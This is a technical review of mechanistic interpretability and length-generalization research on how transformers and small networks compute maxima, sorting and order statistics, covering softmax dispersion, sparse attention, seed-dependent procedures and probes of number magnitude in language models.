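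So the known features of five neurons don't yield an estimate of the network's accuracy. They are consistent with 90% or 99% as well as the actual 95.3%. Random sampling is hard to beat, because a thousand sampled lists give the accuracy to within about 0.7 percentage points (one standard error), and each list takes only about 3,000 multiplications. ARC has made matching sampling on this network a public challenge and would consider success a major research breakthrough. A method has to match sampling on average over many altered copies of the network, because an estimate for a single network could be right by luck. ARC regards full understanding by surprise accounting as harder still.

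This definition arguably demands more than people usually mean by understanding. An engineer can understand how a bridge stands up without deriving its exact load limit. The leave-one-out account also explains why five neurons have their weights, and it was a correct guide to building a better network. But with a partial account, we don't know whether the unexplained neurons carry out the same procedure, correct its errors or do something else. If they do something else, "the network computes leave-one-out maxima" describes only part of the network, not how it gets its answers. ARC says that its approach is ambitious and mechanistic but perhaps not "interpretability", because it ultimately wants an automatic method for producing estimates, which people may not be able to read.

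### What readers added

Two readers of *AlgZoo* took up the challenge and got further with the 432-parameter network. One fitted the recurrent input of neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 with a formula

$$a(\delta)\,M + b(\delta)\,\max(S, 0)$$

where M is the largest number so far, S is the second largest so far, and δ is how long ago the largest appeared. Each neuron has its own coefficients. The fit accounted for 99.2% of the variance, though only about 95% for some subsets of the data. This agrees with the leave-one-out account: a neuron that leaves out the previous input should follow S when that input was the maximum, and M otherwise. The formula also suggests that the network keeps the pair of numbers that the task requires. However, it describes what the neurons hold and not how the weights produce it, and the reader had not examined ten of the sixteen neurons.

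The other reader, Keane, studied how the network behaves as a whole. When Keane set every input except the two largest to zero, accuracy rose to 100%, so the network's mistakes depend on the other eight numbers. Removing almost any single neuron hurt accuracy badly. Neuron 7 makes a fairly pure comparison with the running maximum, as in the derivation above. The network seemed to store the answer's position in a spiral, with the hidden state rotating as the list goes on and the output matrix converting the angle into a position. A correction about a quarter of the size distinguishes lists in which the maximum comes before the runner-up from lists in which it comes after.

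ARC asked whether this could become an estimate of accuracy, with the correlations deduced from the weights rather than just observed. Keane then worked out which neurons are switched on at each step. Once that pattern is known, the ReLUs can be removed and the remaining steps combined into a single matrix. But the formula takes only the largest and second-largest values as inputs, and the network makes no mistakes on such inputs. An estimate of the 4.7% error rate would have to include the other eight numbers.

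These findings fit a network that has learned the outline of a ranking procedure but carries it out imprecisely. Several neurons compute maxima that a person can derive from the weights, which suggests more than a collection of statistical associations. But removing almost any neuron worsens the network's performance, and smaller numbers interfere with its output, so the procedure does not seem to be a clean algorithm.

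### What carries over to transformers

The ReLU identity holds in any network, so a transformer's MLP can use it too. A transformer can also approximate the running maximum at every position in one layer, instead of one step per element, using a causally masked attention head that weights larger numbers more heavily.

A transformer without a causal mask could compute every leave-one-out maximum at once. Each position would attend to all the others, with scores that rise steeply with the number. In (7, 3, 9, 5), the four positions would receive about 9, 9, 7 and 9. An MLP could then mark any position whose own number is at least as large as the one it received. Here that is the third position, and a head in the second layer could copy the 7 from there. In (9, 9, 5), both nines pass this test, and the head correctly copies a 9. A causal mask breaks this design for the same reason that it breaks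 counting. The design shows that a transformer can compute leave-one-out maxima, but it is not evidence that training produces them.

ARC's way of judging explanations also applies to transformers, since it needs only the weights and a distribution of inputs. But the analysis of the smallest network does not carry over, because it relied on the logits being linear within each region and softmax attention is not piecewise linear.

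There appears to be no published neuron-by-neuron or head-by-head account of a transformer trained only to return the second-largest number, the median or the top-k. The closest case is Qi and Zhong's model, which writes a whole sorted list at once. On a list of ten, its ninth output is the second-largest number, its fifth and sixth are the two values averaged to get the median, and its last k are the top-k. The model finds nearly all of these by collecting the whole list, without first finding the maximum in order to exclude it. Collecting the list takes little computation when there are only ten possible numbers, and a model with a larger vocabulary might use a different method.

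Two-layer sorting models provide more indirect evidence. According to Gatmiry and colleagues, Awasthi and Gupta (2023) probed one such model and found something like the next-larger rule after the second attention layer, with the final MLP refining the result. That model could use the numbers it had already output, but a network that outputs only the second-largest number has no earlier outputs to use.

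## Whether selection still works on longer lists

Most of the models described so far worked on lists of one fixed length. The algorithmic and approximation views differ on length generalization, correct performance on lists longer than those in training. A mathematical argument suggests that softmax attention must eventually fail as lists get longer. In some experiments, however, models succeed on lists several times longer than any in training.

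### Why attention weights shrink

Attention weights add up to 1, so every number added to a list takes some weight away from the maximum. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, by Petar Veličković and colleagues, proves a limit on how much weight can remain. Suppose that a head's scores always lie between a lower limit L and an upper limit U, and let R be the difference between them. The numerator of a softmax weight is then at most e^U, and each of the n terms in the denominator is at least e^L, so

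$$a_i \le \frac{e^{U}}{n\,e^{L}} = \frac{e^{R}}{n}$$

Each element's weight is at most a constant divided by the length of the list, so as the list grows, the weight of every element, including the maximum, falls towards zero. This is called dispersion.

The argument requires L and U to stay the same at every length. Veličković and colleagues prove that they do, provided that the input vectors come from a finite set (such as a fixed vocabulary), every layer is a continuous function, and the softmax temperature is fixed and above zero. The temperature, normally 1, divides all the scores before softmax. A finite set of vectors fits inside a bounded region. Feed-forward layers map this region to another bounded region, and attention only takes averages, so its outputs stay within the same bounds as its inputs. The queries and keys, and therefore the scores, stay within fixed bounds however long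 the list is.

The theorem applies to heads at any depth that attend to the whole list, but not to hard attention or to models whose score multipliers or position embeddings grow with the length of the list.

Veličković and colleagues measured the range of scores in Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google, on a code file of about 4,000 tokens. The average range across its heads was 5.69, and e^5.69 is about 296. A head with this range can give no token more than 296/4,000, or 7.4%, of its attention. If the range stayed the same, the limit at 40,000 tokens would be 0.74%. Below 296 tokens, the bound is above 100%, so it doesn't limit how much attention one token can get.

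The widest range in the same model was 14.78, so the bound starts to matter only at about 2.6 million tokens. In the larger Gemma 7B, the widest range was 32.74, which raises that length to about 165 trillion tokens. The theorem holds for every such head, but it has no practical effect on the sharpest heads at any length in use.

### When a smaller weight changes the answer

The model can still answer correctly when the right number gets a small attention weight, because it outputs the number with the highest logit. If a head copies perfectly, a number with 5% of the attention still has the highest logit when the other 95% is spread evenly over a hundred different numbers, each of which gets less than 1%.

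The theorem also limits only the weight on each single position, so several copies of the same value can together get more. A long list from a fixed vocabulary has to contain repeats, and the weights on the copies of the maximum add up. In an idealised version of Gross and colleagues' models, scores rise by 1.236 per unit and lists can be any length. If this model is given a random list of 6,400 numbers from 0 to 63, the number 63 appears about 100 times. Each copy gets about 0.7% of the attention, but together they get about 71%, and this total stays the same however long the list becomes.

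Lists are still hard for this model when the maximum appears only once among values close to it, since four 40s are enough to outweigh a single 41. On such lists, errors begin long before the bound has any effect, because the maximum's score can be only slightly above the next highest even when the full range of scores is large. That range is about 78 in this model, so the bound rules nothing out until the list has about 7 × 10³³ elements.

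Veličković and colleagues use the same kind of list to prove that dispersion must eventually cause errors. They compare a list of identical numbers with a copy in which one number is larger. Once the larger number's weight is too small for the computer's arithmetic to register, a one-head model produces the same output for both lists, so it must get at least one of them wrong. The proof guarantees this when n exceeds e^R/ε, where ε is the relative precision of the arithmetic. For Gemma 2B's average range, that is about 38,000 elements in the 16-bit format bfloat16 and about 2.5 billion in 32-bit arithmetic. The paper only sketches the argument for deeper transformers.

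The theorem shows that no softmax transformer of this kind can find the maximum of every list at every length, but experiments are needed to determine whether a trained model will fail on typical lists of a particular length.

### Finding the maximum among 16,384 items

Veličković and colleagues trained a small network with one attention head on a task they call max retrieval. Each item has a priority, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and one of ten classes. The network must output the class of the item with the highest priority. A two-layer MLP processes each item before attention, and another turns the attention output into an answer. The query carries no useful information, so the head must rank items by their keys alone.

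Training used sets of 5 to 16 items. The results below are averages over ten seeds, and guessing would give 10%.

| Items | Ordinary softmax | Adaptive temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| 64 | 94.3% | 94.5% |
| 256 | 81.3% | 82.1% |
| 1,024 | 53.8% | 57.7% |
| 4,096 | 22.6% | 24.9% |
| 16,384 | 12.4% | 14.0% |

The network's accuracy declines gradually as lists get longer. It is still good at four times the training length, but close to chance at a thousand times that length.

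Longer lists make this task harder because they have more competitors and because those competitors are closer to the maximum, since more items share the same interval. The average gap between the two highest priorities is 1/(n + 1), which is about 0.06 for 16 items and 0.00006 for 16,384. If the score rises by 100 as the priority goes from 0 to 1, the maximum gets roughly 87% of the attention among 16 items but only about 9% among 1,024. A range of 100 is far too wide for the bound e^R/n to explain this drop, so crowding near the top must be responsible. The slope of the scores would have to grow in proportion to the length of the list to keep the same weight on the maximum.

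Adaptive temperature is meant to sharpen attention without retraining. It measures the entropy of the attention weights, which is higher when attention is more spread out. It then uses a fitted formula to choose a temperature, never above 1, and divides the scores by it. A temperature of ½, for example, doubles every score and therefore every margin. The largest gain was 3.9 percentage points, at 1,024 items.

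Sharper attention helps most when the right item already has the highest score. On long lists another item sometimes scores higher, and Veličković and colleagues point out that a temperature of zero would then make accuracy worse. The head's learned scores only approximately increase with an item's value, which did little harm among 16 well-separated items. The approximation view predicts this kind of failure, which is separate from dispersion. The published accuracies do not show how many errors come from each.

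Training also limits how sharp a head can become. The range of scores can't exceed a product of the sizes of the query and key matrices and of the vectors they multiply, so sharp attention needs large weights. Veličković and colleagues penalized large weights in the max-retrieval network to reduce overfitting.

They also fine-tuned Gemma 2B on thirty textbook algorithms written out as text. Applying the fitted temperature formula only after training did not work well, partly because a single number often spans several tokens. When they also used it during fine-tuning, the model did better on nearly all the algorithms. The exceptions included heapsort and bubble sort, possibly because their inputs are longer than those used to fit the formula.

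### Attention that ignores low scores

If softmax always gives some weight to irrelevant elements, another solution is to replace it. Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, tested α-entmax, which gives a weight of exactly zero to every element whose score is below a threshold. For α = 1.5, the value they used, the weights are

$$a_i = \text{ReLU}\big(\tfrac12 s_i - \tau\big)^2$$

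where τ is chosen so that the weights add up to 1. In a list with one 9 and twenty 7s, scored by value, τ is 3.5. The 9 gets a weight of (4.5 − 3.5)² = 1 and each 7 gets 0. Softmax gave the 9 only 27%. Any margin of 2 or more gives the maximum all of the attention, regardless of the number of competitors, whereas the margin that softmax needs grows with the logarithm of that number.

With a smaller margin Δ and very many equal competitors, the maximum's weight approaches (Δ/2)² instead of zero. This limit exceeds the competitors' combined weight only if Δ is above about 1.41. For a margin of 1, the weight levels off at 25%, so a list with many copies of the runner-up can still produce a wrong answer.

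Vasylenko and colleagues also tested a version called ASEntmax, in which each head multiplies its scores by a learned factor that depends on the input and the list's length. It kept accuracy above 60% on max retrieval at 4,096 items, with the same data and architecture as Veličković and colleagues. In the earlier experiment, softmax reached 22.6% and adaptive temperature 24.9% at that length, although these figures come from separate training runs.

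Vasylenko and colleagues compared more methods for sorting, using two-layer transformers with a training length of 64. The table gives the percentage of lists each model sorted without a mistake.

| Attention | Length 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Softmax, scores scaled with log n | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Top-k, k = 32 | 100 | 92.5 | 0 | 0 |
| α-entmax | 100 | 99.3 | 57.8 | 0 |
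| ASEntmax | 100 | 100 | 79.7 | 0 |

Top-k attention keeps the 32 highest scores at each position and discards the rest before computing the weights. The designers chose the number 32, and ordinary software picks out the highest scores, so top-k attention is not evidence that a transformer has learned to compute the top-k of a list. The network learns only the scores, and the 32 highest-scoring positions hold the 32 largest numbers only if larger numbers get higher scores.

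Dispersion is probably only part of the reason softmax fell from 100% to 0%. The vocabulary had only 32 numbers, so a list of 128 contains each number four times on average, and the model has to write each one exactly as many times as it appears. Counting copies is a different problem from finding the next larger number, and Qi and Zhong's third model failed at it. A single miscount also makes the whole answer wrong.

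In the same paper, softmax did much better at a lookup task, where the model finds the values stored under given keys. A four-layer softmax model trained at length 64 answered 80.2% of test sequences correctly at length 16,384, where the max-retrieval network was close to guessing. At length 65,536, the softmax model's accuracy fell to 3.0%, while ASEntmax still reached 95.3%. Longer lists in a ranking task tend to contain values closer to the correct one, but in a lookup a key either matches or doesn't, so wrong keys need not score close to the right one, however many there are.

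### The argument from short programs

Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, reached a more optimistic conclusion. They start by observing that a transformer without positional encodings defines a function on lists of every length. If training on short lists produces weights that implement a correct general procedure, the same weights should work on longer ones. The question is then which tasks are likely to produce such weights in training.

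Their answer uses RASP-L, a restricted version of RASP. Its variables are small integers, and programs may compare positions or move to the next or previous one but can't do other arithmetic on them. It also adds the minimum and maximum as built-in operations. The conjecture is that a transformer trained to near-perfect accuracy is likely to generalize to longer inputs under three conditions:

- A single causal transformer can solve the task at every length.
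- A short RASP-L program describes the solution.
- The training data is varied enough that no shorter program fits it but fails elsewhere.

Sorting a list without repeats has a short program because each step outputs the smallest number larger than the last, which takes one line if the minimum is a built-in operation. Zhou and colleagues trained two-layer models to sort distinct numbers from a vocabulary of 100. When the maximum training length was at least 35, the models generalized well to lists of 50, judging by the median of 20 seeds. Models also generalized when finding the most frequent element of a list, another task with a short program. Addition and deciding whether a string contains an odd number of ones have no simple program. On the standard forms of these two tasks, accuracy was no better than chance for inputs only five tokens longer than those in training.

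In one experiment, Zhou and colleagues tested an order statistic directly, though not at a new length. They trained a transformer to compute the logical AND of 20 bits, which is the minimum of the bits. The last five bits were always 1 in the training strings, so a model could have ignored those bits and still fit the strings perfectly. When the researchers put a zero among those five bits, the model was right 100% of the time. A one-line program can check all the bits for a zero, and limiting the check to the first 15 requires an extra condition.

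Zhou and colleagues call their conjecture phenomenological because it predicts which tasks will generalize, not how the network solves them. They don't claim that the trained weights resemble the program. The conjecture also can't predict how far a model will generalize. Finding the shortest program that fits a training set is probably intractable, so in practice researchers call a task simple if they find a short program for it and hard if they don't. A task's simplicity also depends on which operations are built into the language. Selecting the maximum is simple in RASP-L partly because the language provides that operation.

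There is also evidence that models don't always learn the available short program. In a counting task, where the model writes all the numbers from a to b, models trained on lengths of 60 or more were almost perfect on lengths up to 150. Models trained on sequences of a single length didn't generalize at all, although the same program would have fitted their data. When Zhou and colleagues gave trained models random sequences instead of correct partial answers, the models almost always added 1 to the last number, as the program would. But the models trained on shorter sequences didn't reliably stop at the right point.

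The conjecture and the dispersion theorem are compatible. Zhou and colleagues allow infinite weights, which let softmax put all its attention on one element at any length. They expect real models to degrade eventually. Their sorting models had to generalize only from length 35 to length 50, an increase of about 40%. At such lengths, a trained head may have enough margin that dispersion doesn't matter.

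### Teaching the next-larger rule directly

Awasthi and Gupta (2023), in *Improving Length-Generalization in Transformers via Task Hinting*, tested sorting over a wider range. They trained two-layer transformers on lists of up to 20 numbers from 1 to 100, with repeats, and 80% of the lists had at most five numbers. They used no lists of more than 20 numbers to train or choose a model, whereas Vasylenko and colleagues selected their checkpoints by performance at eight times the training length.

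With standard training, more data raised accuracy on lists of 50 from 64% to almost 90%, but accuracy on lists of 100 stayed below 1% regardless of the amount of data or model depth. Awasthi and Gupta then added a second task, called a hint, in which the model receives a list and one of its elements and must name the next element in sorted order. The two tasks share all the weights except the final output layer, and training alternates between them. With the hint, accuracy on lists of 100 rose to 52.4%. It reached 92.6% when about 10% of the training lists contained additional repeats, while a model trained on the same lists without the hint stayed near zero.

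The extra repeats probably helped because longer lists from the same vocabulary contain more of them. A random list of 20 numbers from 1 to 100 has about two repeats on average, while a list of 100 has about 37. A model that fails on lists of 100 may be failing because of repeats, smaller gaps between values or the number of competitors, and a single accuracy figure isn't enough to tell these causes apart.

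To see what the layers compute, Awasthi and Gupta compared the vectors inside the model with the vectors it uses to read and write each number. Take the list (5, 17, 43, 78, 92):

- After the first attention layer, each number in the unsorted list mostly represents itself, and the separator points most strongly towards 5, the minimum.
- After the second attention layer, a 43 in the sorted half represents both 43 and 78, its successor.
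- The last MLP reduces the part for 43, so the model writes 78.

The model trained with hints found the minimum and the successor more reliably than the standard model, especially on lists longer than those in training. This fits the algorithmic view well, because both models show the same recognisable steps, and the steps are more accurate when the output is. However, the evidence is correlational, since Awasthi and Gupta did not alter the models' internal vectors to see whether the answer changed. The steps also can't be the whole procedure, because the next-larger rule skips repeated numbers, yet the hinted model correctly sorted 92.6% of lists that typically contain dozens of repeats.

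When the hint was a second task of finding which of two numbers occurred less often, the model did worse on long lists than with no hint. Awasthi and Gupta conjecture that a hint works when it matches the procedure the network already tends to learn.

They also tried multiplying the scores by β log n, with β learned separately for each attention layer. A fixed margin Δ then becomes βΔ log n, and n competitors at that margin have a combined weight of about n^(1 − βΔ) relative to the maximum, which shrinks as the list grows if βΔ is above 1. Without hints, the change raised accuracy on lists of 100 from 0 to 45.2%, so dispersion was probably part of the problem. Yet the model that reached 92.6% at five times its longest training length used ordinary softmax. Vasylenko and colleagues' sorting model, which also scaled its scores with log n, failed completely at twice its training length. Its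 vocabulary had only 32 numbers, so its lists contained many more duplicates, and sharper attention does not help a model count them.

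## Whether training always finds the same procedure

Qi and Zhong's sorting models learned different methods, but the models also had different tasks and attention masks. Gatmiry and colleagues kept the task, the architecture and the order of the training data fixed and changed only the random initial weights. Their models learned one of two procedures, and only one of these worked on longer lists. This result contradicts the algorithmic view, on which every run should have learned the same procedure.

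### Removing the second attention layer

Each model has two layers, with one attention head and one MLP per layer, and a causal mask. The models have no positional encodings, partly because position embeddings led to hard-to-interpret algorithms in early experiments. In most runs the model reads 16 different integers and a separator, then writes the integers from smallest to largest. The one-layer sorting models showed that one attention layer is enough for this task, so the second is spare capacity. Training ran for 60,000 steps of 4,096 fresh lists each, or about 246 million lists, and accuracy reached 100% early on.

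Removing the second attention layer either left a trained model's accuracy at 100% or reduced it to about zero in almost every case. Removing the first attention layer reduced every model's accuracy to zero. Gatmiry and colleagues call a model single-stage if it still sorts without its second attention layer, and two-stage if it doesn't. Two-stage models trained on lists of 16 sorted far longer lists almost perfectly, up to lists that contain the whole vocabulary, but single-stage models did not.

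### Candidate sets and upper bounds

After writing a number, a single-stage model attends most to the next larger number in the list and partly to others a little further up, so the attention output is a mixture of these numbers. The model can answer correctly even when the right number doesn't get the most attention, as McDougall's one-layer model did with three close numbers. Gatmiry and colleagues call the numbers that receive a non-trivial share of the attention the candidate set. With a cut-off of 4%, single-stage models have about 3.6 candidates per step at the training length. The hypothesis is that the two MLPs and the final matrix then pick the right candidate from the mixture.

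In a two-stage model, both attention layers search for the next number, and each has only about 1.5 candidates at the training length. At typical gaps, the first layer attends most to the correct number about 86% of the time and the second layer about 99.5% of the time.

The second layer may do better because the first one has already narrowed the search. Any number in the list larger than the last one written is at least as large as the next one to write. Suppose a model has just written 250 and its first layer attends to 270. Even if 270 is wrong, the correct number must lie between 251 and 270, so the second layer only has to rank the numbers in that range.

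To test this, Gatmiry and colleagues wrote the second layer's attention score as a function of four numbers:

$$s(z, x, t, y) = q(z, x) \cdot k(t, y)$$

Here z is the number just written and t is a number in the list that the second layer might attend to. From the position of z, the first layer attends to x, and from the position of t it attends to y. The score depends strongly on x but hardly on y, and numbers between z and x get high scores.

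They then forced the first layer to attend to a chosen number x after the model had written 250, and averaged the results over 23 two-stage models. As x increased, the number that the second layer attended to most also increased, usually staying between 250 and x. It levelled off at about 300 even for much larger x, and the pattern did not hold when x was very close to 250. When the first layer's attention was split equally among two, three or four numbers, the second layer stayed close to the smallest of them. This helps with sorting because the next number to write is the smallest candidate above 250.

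The intervention shows that the first layer's choice steers the second layer's attention. Gatmiry and colleagues hypothesize, but have not shown, that the narrower window is what makes the second layer so accurate.

The layers also divide the work by the size of the gap to the next number. As this gap grows, the first layer attends less to the unsorted list and more to the separator and to numbers already written, none of which can be the answer. Removing the second attention layer ruins a two-stage model's accuracy on whole lists, but most of these models still predict the next number perfectly when it is only 1 larger. The results are less consistent when broken down by the number just written. At a gap of 1, the first layer alone was close to chance after small numbers and reliable only after numbers above about 250. At a gap of 10 it got at most about 70% right, and at a gap of 50 it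 got almost none right.

Gatmiry and colleagues also redirected each layer's attention to a wrong number in the list and counted how often the model wrote that number. To isolate the first layer's effect on the answer, they redirected only the path that bypasses the second attention layer. This worked for some models at a gap of 1, much less often at 10 and almost never at 20. Redirecting the second layer worked nearly every time at the larger gaps. At a gap of 1, success rates varied widely between models, and on about 20% of inputs either intervention was enough by itself.

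The two-stage models therefore vary somewhat. In 13 of the 15 that Gatmiry and colleagues checked, the second attention layer needed only the output of the first MLP, and removing everything else from its input reduced accuracy by at most 0.05%. The other two used additional information.

### Why runs of consecutive numbers are hard

The single-stage models are the ones that sort random lists perfectly but fail on a shuffled run of consecutive integers. For example, if a head's score falls by 0.2 for every unit above the next number, the next number gets about 95% of the attention when the remaining numbers are 15 apart. In a long run of consecutive integers it gets about 18%, and the MLPs have to pick it out from many other numbers that also get attention.

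How often close numbers occur depends on the length of the list. If K different numbers come from a vocabulary of N, the average gap is (N + 1)/(K + 1), and the chance that the next number is exactly 1 larger is K/N. For a vocabulary of 256:

| List length | Mean gap | Next number is 1 larger | Next three numbers are consecutive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 15.1 | 6.3% | 0.02% |
| 64 | 4.0 | 25% | 1.5% |
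| 128 | 2.0 | 50% | 12% |
| 256 | 1.0 | 100% | 100% |

A training list of 16 contains about one gap of 1 on average, but almost never several in a row. Longer lists contain many such runs, which is why a model can have perfect test accuracy at length 16 and fail at length 128, even though the rule it has to apply is the same.

Both parts of this explanation appear in earlier work. In *Neural Execution Engines*, Yan, Swersky and colleagues (2020) trained transformers to sort up to eight numbers and found that the models confused close values, such as 53 and 54, and that attention became blurred after about eight output steps. They added a learned mask that hid the numbers already written, and the resulting model sorted lists of 100 without error. Gatmiry and colleagues connect the two problems by pointing out that longer lists contain more close values. At eight times the training length,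 the first layer of a single-stage model has 8.7 candidates per step, compared with 3.1 for a two-stage model.

To check the role of the gaps, Gatmiry and colleagues trained 50 models at each of several list lengths from 4 to 64, with a vocabulary of 256. At a training length of 32, single-stage models got 89% of the numbers right on a fully consecutive list. Two-stage models got all of them right, even though the probability that a random list is consecutive is only about 10⁻³⁹. At a training length of 64, where small gaps are common, the single-stage models also got them all right. So a single-stage model can handle consecutive numbers if its training data contains enough numbers that are close together.

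Every model of both types handles gaps up to some size and fails abruptly beyond it. This limit is lower for models trained on longer lists, where wide gaps are rarer, though two-stage models usually handle larger gaps than single-stage models trained at the same length. So none of the models has learned the next-larger rule for every possible gap. The two-stage models handle a wider range of gaps, which happens to include those in longer lists.

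Every two-stage model trained on lists of at least 16 numbers generalized almost perfectly to length 256, but no model trained on shorter lists generalized perfectly. Among the models trained on lists of four, those whose first layer attended more to the list at a gap of 1 did better at length 256 (correlation 0.77). This fits the idea that specialization between layers helps, but the correlation doesn't establish that it does.

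### Steering the outcome

When Gatmiry and colleagues drew the random initial weights of both layers with a standard deviation of 0.01 and used a vocabulary of 128, 26 of 100 models became two-stage. Raising only the second layer's standard deviation to 0.013 made all 100 two-stage, and raising only the first layer's to 0.012 made none two-stage.

Gatmiry and colleagues think it plausible that larger initial weights produce larger gradients, so the layer with larger weights develops structure first. If the first layer solves the task before the second develops, training does not push the second to become useful. Consistent with this, the second layer of single-stage models almost never attends to the number the model is about to output. Steered models mostly generalize like others of their type, but a second layer whose initial weights are too large can end up doing too much of the computation,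 and some of these models did worse on long lists.

Changing the scale of both layers together has a less regular effect. At very small scales, each type appears about half the time, and at very large scales, nearly every model is single-stage. In between, the more common type varies with the scale.

The difficulty of the task also affects which procedure a model learns. With a vocabulary of 64, nearly all models were single-stage, and with 512, most were two-stage. Widening the embedding had the opposite effect. With a vocabulary of 256, every model with 32 dimensions was two-stage and none with 80 was. Gatmiry and colleagues hypothesize that a single attention layer has more trouble telling neighbouring numbers apart when the vocabulary is large, and that wider embeddings may make this easier. If so, models learn to use the second layer when the task is hard relative to their capacity.

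Li and McClelland (2022), in *Systematic Generalization and Emergent Structures in Transformers Trained on Structured Tasks*, trained models to sort items by shape, then by colour, then by texture. On sequences longer than those in training, one-layer models predicted 76% of item features correctly with one head and 91% with two, while two-layer models reached 99.6%. In the two-layer models, the first layer attended to items of the same shape and the second to the next item to write. All four seeds showed this pattern. Four is a small sample, but the outcome would plausibly vary less when the task needs both layers.

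Training can produce more outcomes when a model has more spare layers. Gatmiry and colleagues trained four-layer models from 50 seeds and found that some needed two attention layers, some three and some all four. None worked with only the first layer, but starting the later layers with smaller weights produced 14 models that did. Those 14 failed on long lists, while the rest generalized. The mechanisms found in two-layer models did not carry over neatly to the four-layer models, and the candidate sets did not shrink from layer to layer.

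Training outcomes depend on the seed in other tasks as well as sorting. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from hundreds of seeds to add numbers at lengths up to 35 and tested them at length 40. At many model sizes, the models formed one cluster that generalized well and another that did poorly. The clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with a continuous measure of error, so all-or-nothing scoring did not create them. An average over a few seeds can therefore give a performance level that individual training runs rarely produce. This caution applies to many of the length-generalization figures for sorting, which come from few runs.

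### Finding the minimum and paying with coins

Gatmiry and colleagues trained the same architecture on two related tasks. They chose the vocabulary and the initial scale to make both types of solution appear about equally often, so the proportions are not evidence of which type is more common in general.

The simpler task is to find the smallest of 16 numbers, which is only the first step of sorting. The numbers run from 1 to 4,096 and can repeat. On this task, the single-stage models generalize better to longer lists. Two-stage models do worse when many numbers lie close to the minimum. Single-stage models handle those lists better but do worse on some lists that contain duplicates.

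Gatmiry and colleagues hypothesize that a second layer helps produce the larger margin needed when competitors are repeated. They leave the mechanism behind the failure on crowded lists to future work.

A rough calculation supports the idea that crowding matters more than duplicates on longer lists. A random list of 16 numbers has, on average, about 0.4 other numbers within 100 of the minimum, while a list of 1,024 has about 25. Even at the longer length, there is only about one extra copy of the second-smallest number for every four lists. Longer lists therefore mostly test the weakness of the two-stage models.

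In the other task, the model receives a set of coin values and a target, and repeatedly subtracts the largest coin that fits. With coins of 1, 5 and 8 and a target of 14, it should write the remainders 6, 1 and 0. Each step looks for the largest coin that is no larger than the remainder, the reverse of the search in sorting. Training used sets of eight coins. As in sorting, models that relied more on the second attention layer tended to generalize better to larger sets, but the relationship was weaker and the models did not split cleanly into two groups.

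### Whether simpler solutions generalize better

Many researchers expect neural networks to favor simple solutions, a tendency called simplicity bias, and expect those solutions to work better on unfamiliar inputs. If a simpler solution means one with fewer attention layers, the results for minimum-finding fit this expectation and those for sorting contradict it. Gatmiry and colleagues conclude that simplicity alone doesn't predict how a model behaves outside its training distribution. Its behavior there depends on whether the inputs on which its solution fails become more common.

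The conclusion seems right, but the sorting result does not show that two stages are always better than one. Gatmiry and colleagues trained models with two heads per layer, at a width where every model turned out to be single-stage, and all of them generalized. One-layer models with two heads also generalized, while those with one head failed, so a second head can do what the second layer does for generalization. It isn't obvious that two heads in one layer are more complex than one head in each of two layers. Training sometimes left a spare second layer unused, but in the models with two heads per layer, removing either head from a layer that the model used destroyed most of its accuracy.

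Counting layers is also only one way to measure simplicity. Zhou and colleagues' conjecture is about the length of the program that solves the task, and a model with more layers can run an equally short program. In an extreme case, *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* translates two models trained to find the most frequent character in a string. The literal translation is 56 lines long for the one-layer model and about 16 million for the four-layer model, but pruning reduces both to three lines.

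The sorting program in the same paper uses attention only once, and it came from a model that generalized to longer inputs. The difference between this result and the single-stage failures may come from the training data rather than the number of stages. The sorting model trained on inputs of many lengths up to about 50, so its training data probably included crowded lists much more often than the data for a model trained only at length 16.

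Gatmiry and colleagues say their findings complicate the conjecture but don't refute it. Some of their models came close to behaving like the short program for sorting distinct numbers, while others with the same architecture and data did not. The existence of a short program makes generalization possible but doesn't determine which solution a given training run will find.

Evidence from tasks other than ranking is mixed too. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) reports that transformers generalize better when trained with an optimizer called sharpness-aware minimization, and attributes this partly to a weaker simplicity bias. In *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025), strengthening the bias in pretrained image models improved accuracy on both familiar and shifted data, with relative gains of 4.8% to 9.9%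 on a set of wildlife photographs.

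## What probing and interventions show in language models

The small models in the previous sections learned little besides ranking numbers. A pretrained language model learns about numbers as a by-product of learning to predict text, and its calculation may be spread over dozens of layers. Researchers study such models mostly with probes and interventions.

### Reading magnitude and order from activations

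Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, probed seven openly available models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They asked each model which of two numbers is larger, with one in ordinary notation and the other in scientific notation, such as 580 and 5.7 × 10². For each layer, they trained a linear probe to predict a number's logarithm from a weighted sum of the activations at the number's last token. In the best layer of Mistral-7B, the median error was about 2.3% of the number's size.

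This precision depended on narrow, artificial prompts. On text from scientific papers, the median error rose to 19%. A probe trained only on ordinary decimals explained 56% of the variance for numbers in scientific notation, and one trained only on scientific notation explained 34% for ordinary decimals. A probe trained on both formats explained over 99%.

An error of 2.3% is also too large for ranking close numbers such as 570 and 580, which differ by only 1.8%. When Yuchi and colleagues compared two decoded magnitudes, accuracy began to drop once the numbers were within a factor of two of each other, and it was no better than chance when they were within about 15%.

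They got better results by training a probe to predict directly which number was larger, from the activations at the end of the prompt. This probe was right far more often than the models' own answers:

| Model | Model's answer | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 50.8% | 98.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 50.0% | 96.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 53.4% | 93.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 55.1% | 94.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.0% | 98.9% |

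Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and two of the models almost always named the second number. The models made no errors when both numbers were in the same notation, so the difficulty was mixed notation. GPT-4.1, a larger OpenAI model, answered 94.2% of the mixed questions correctly.

The two columns are not fully comparable because the probes were trained on many examples of the task, while the models saw only one example in the prompt. After fine-tuning on the task, the seven models answered 91.6% of the questions correctly on average, so much of the gap came from the lack of training.

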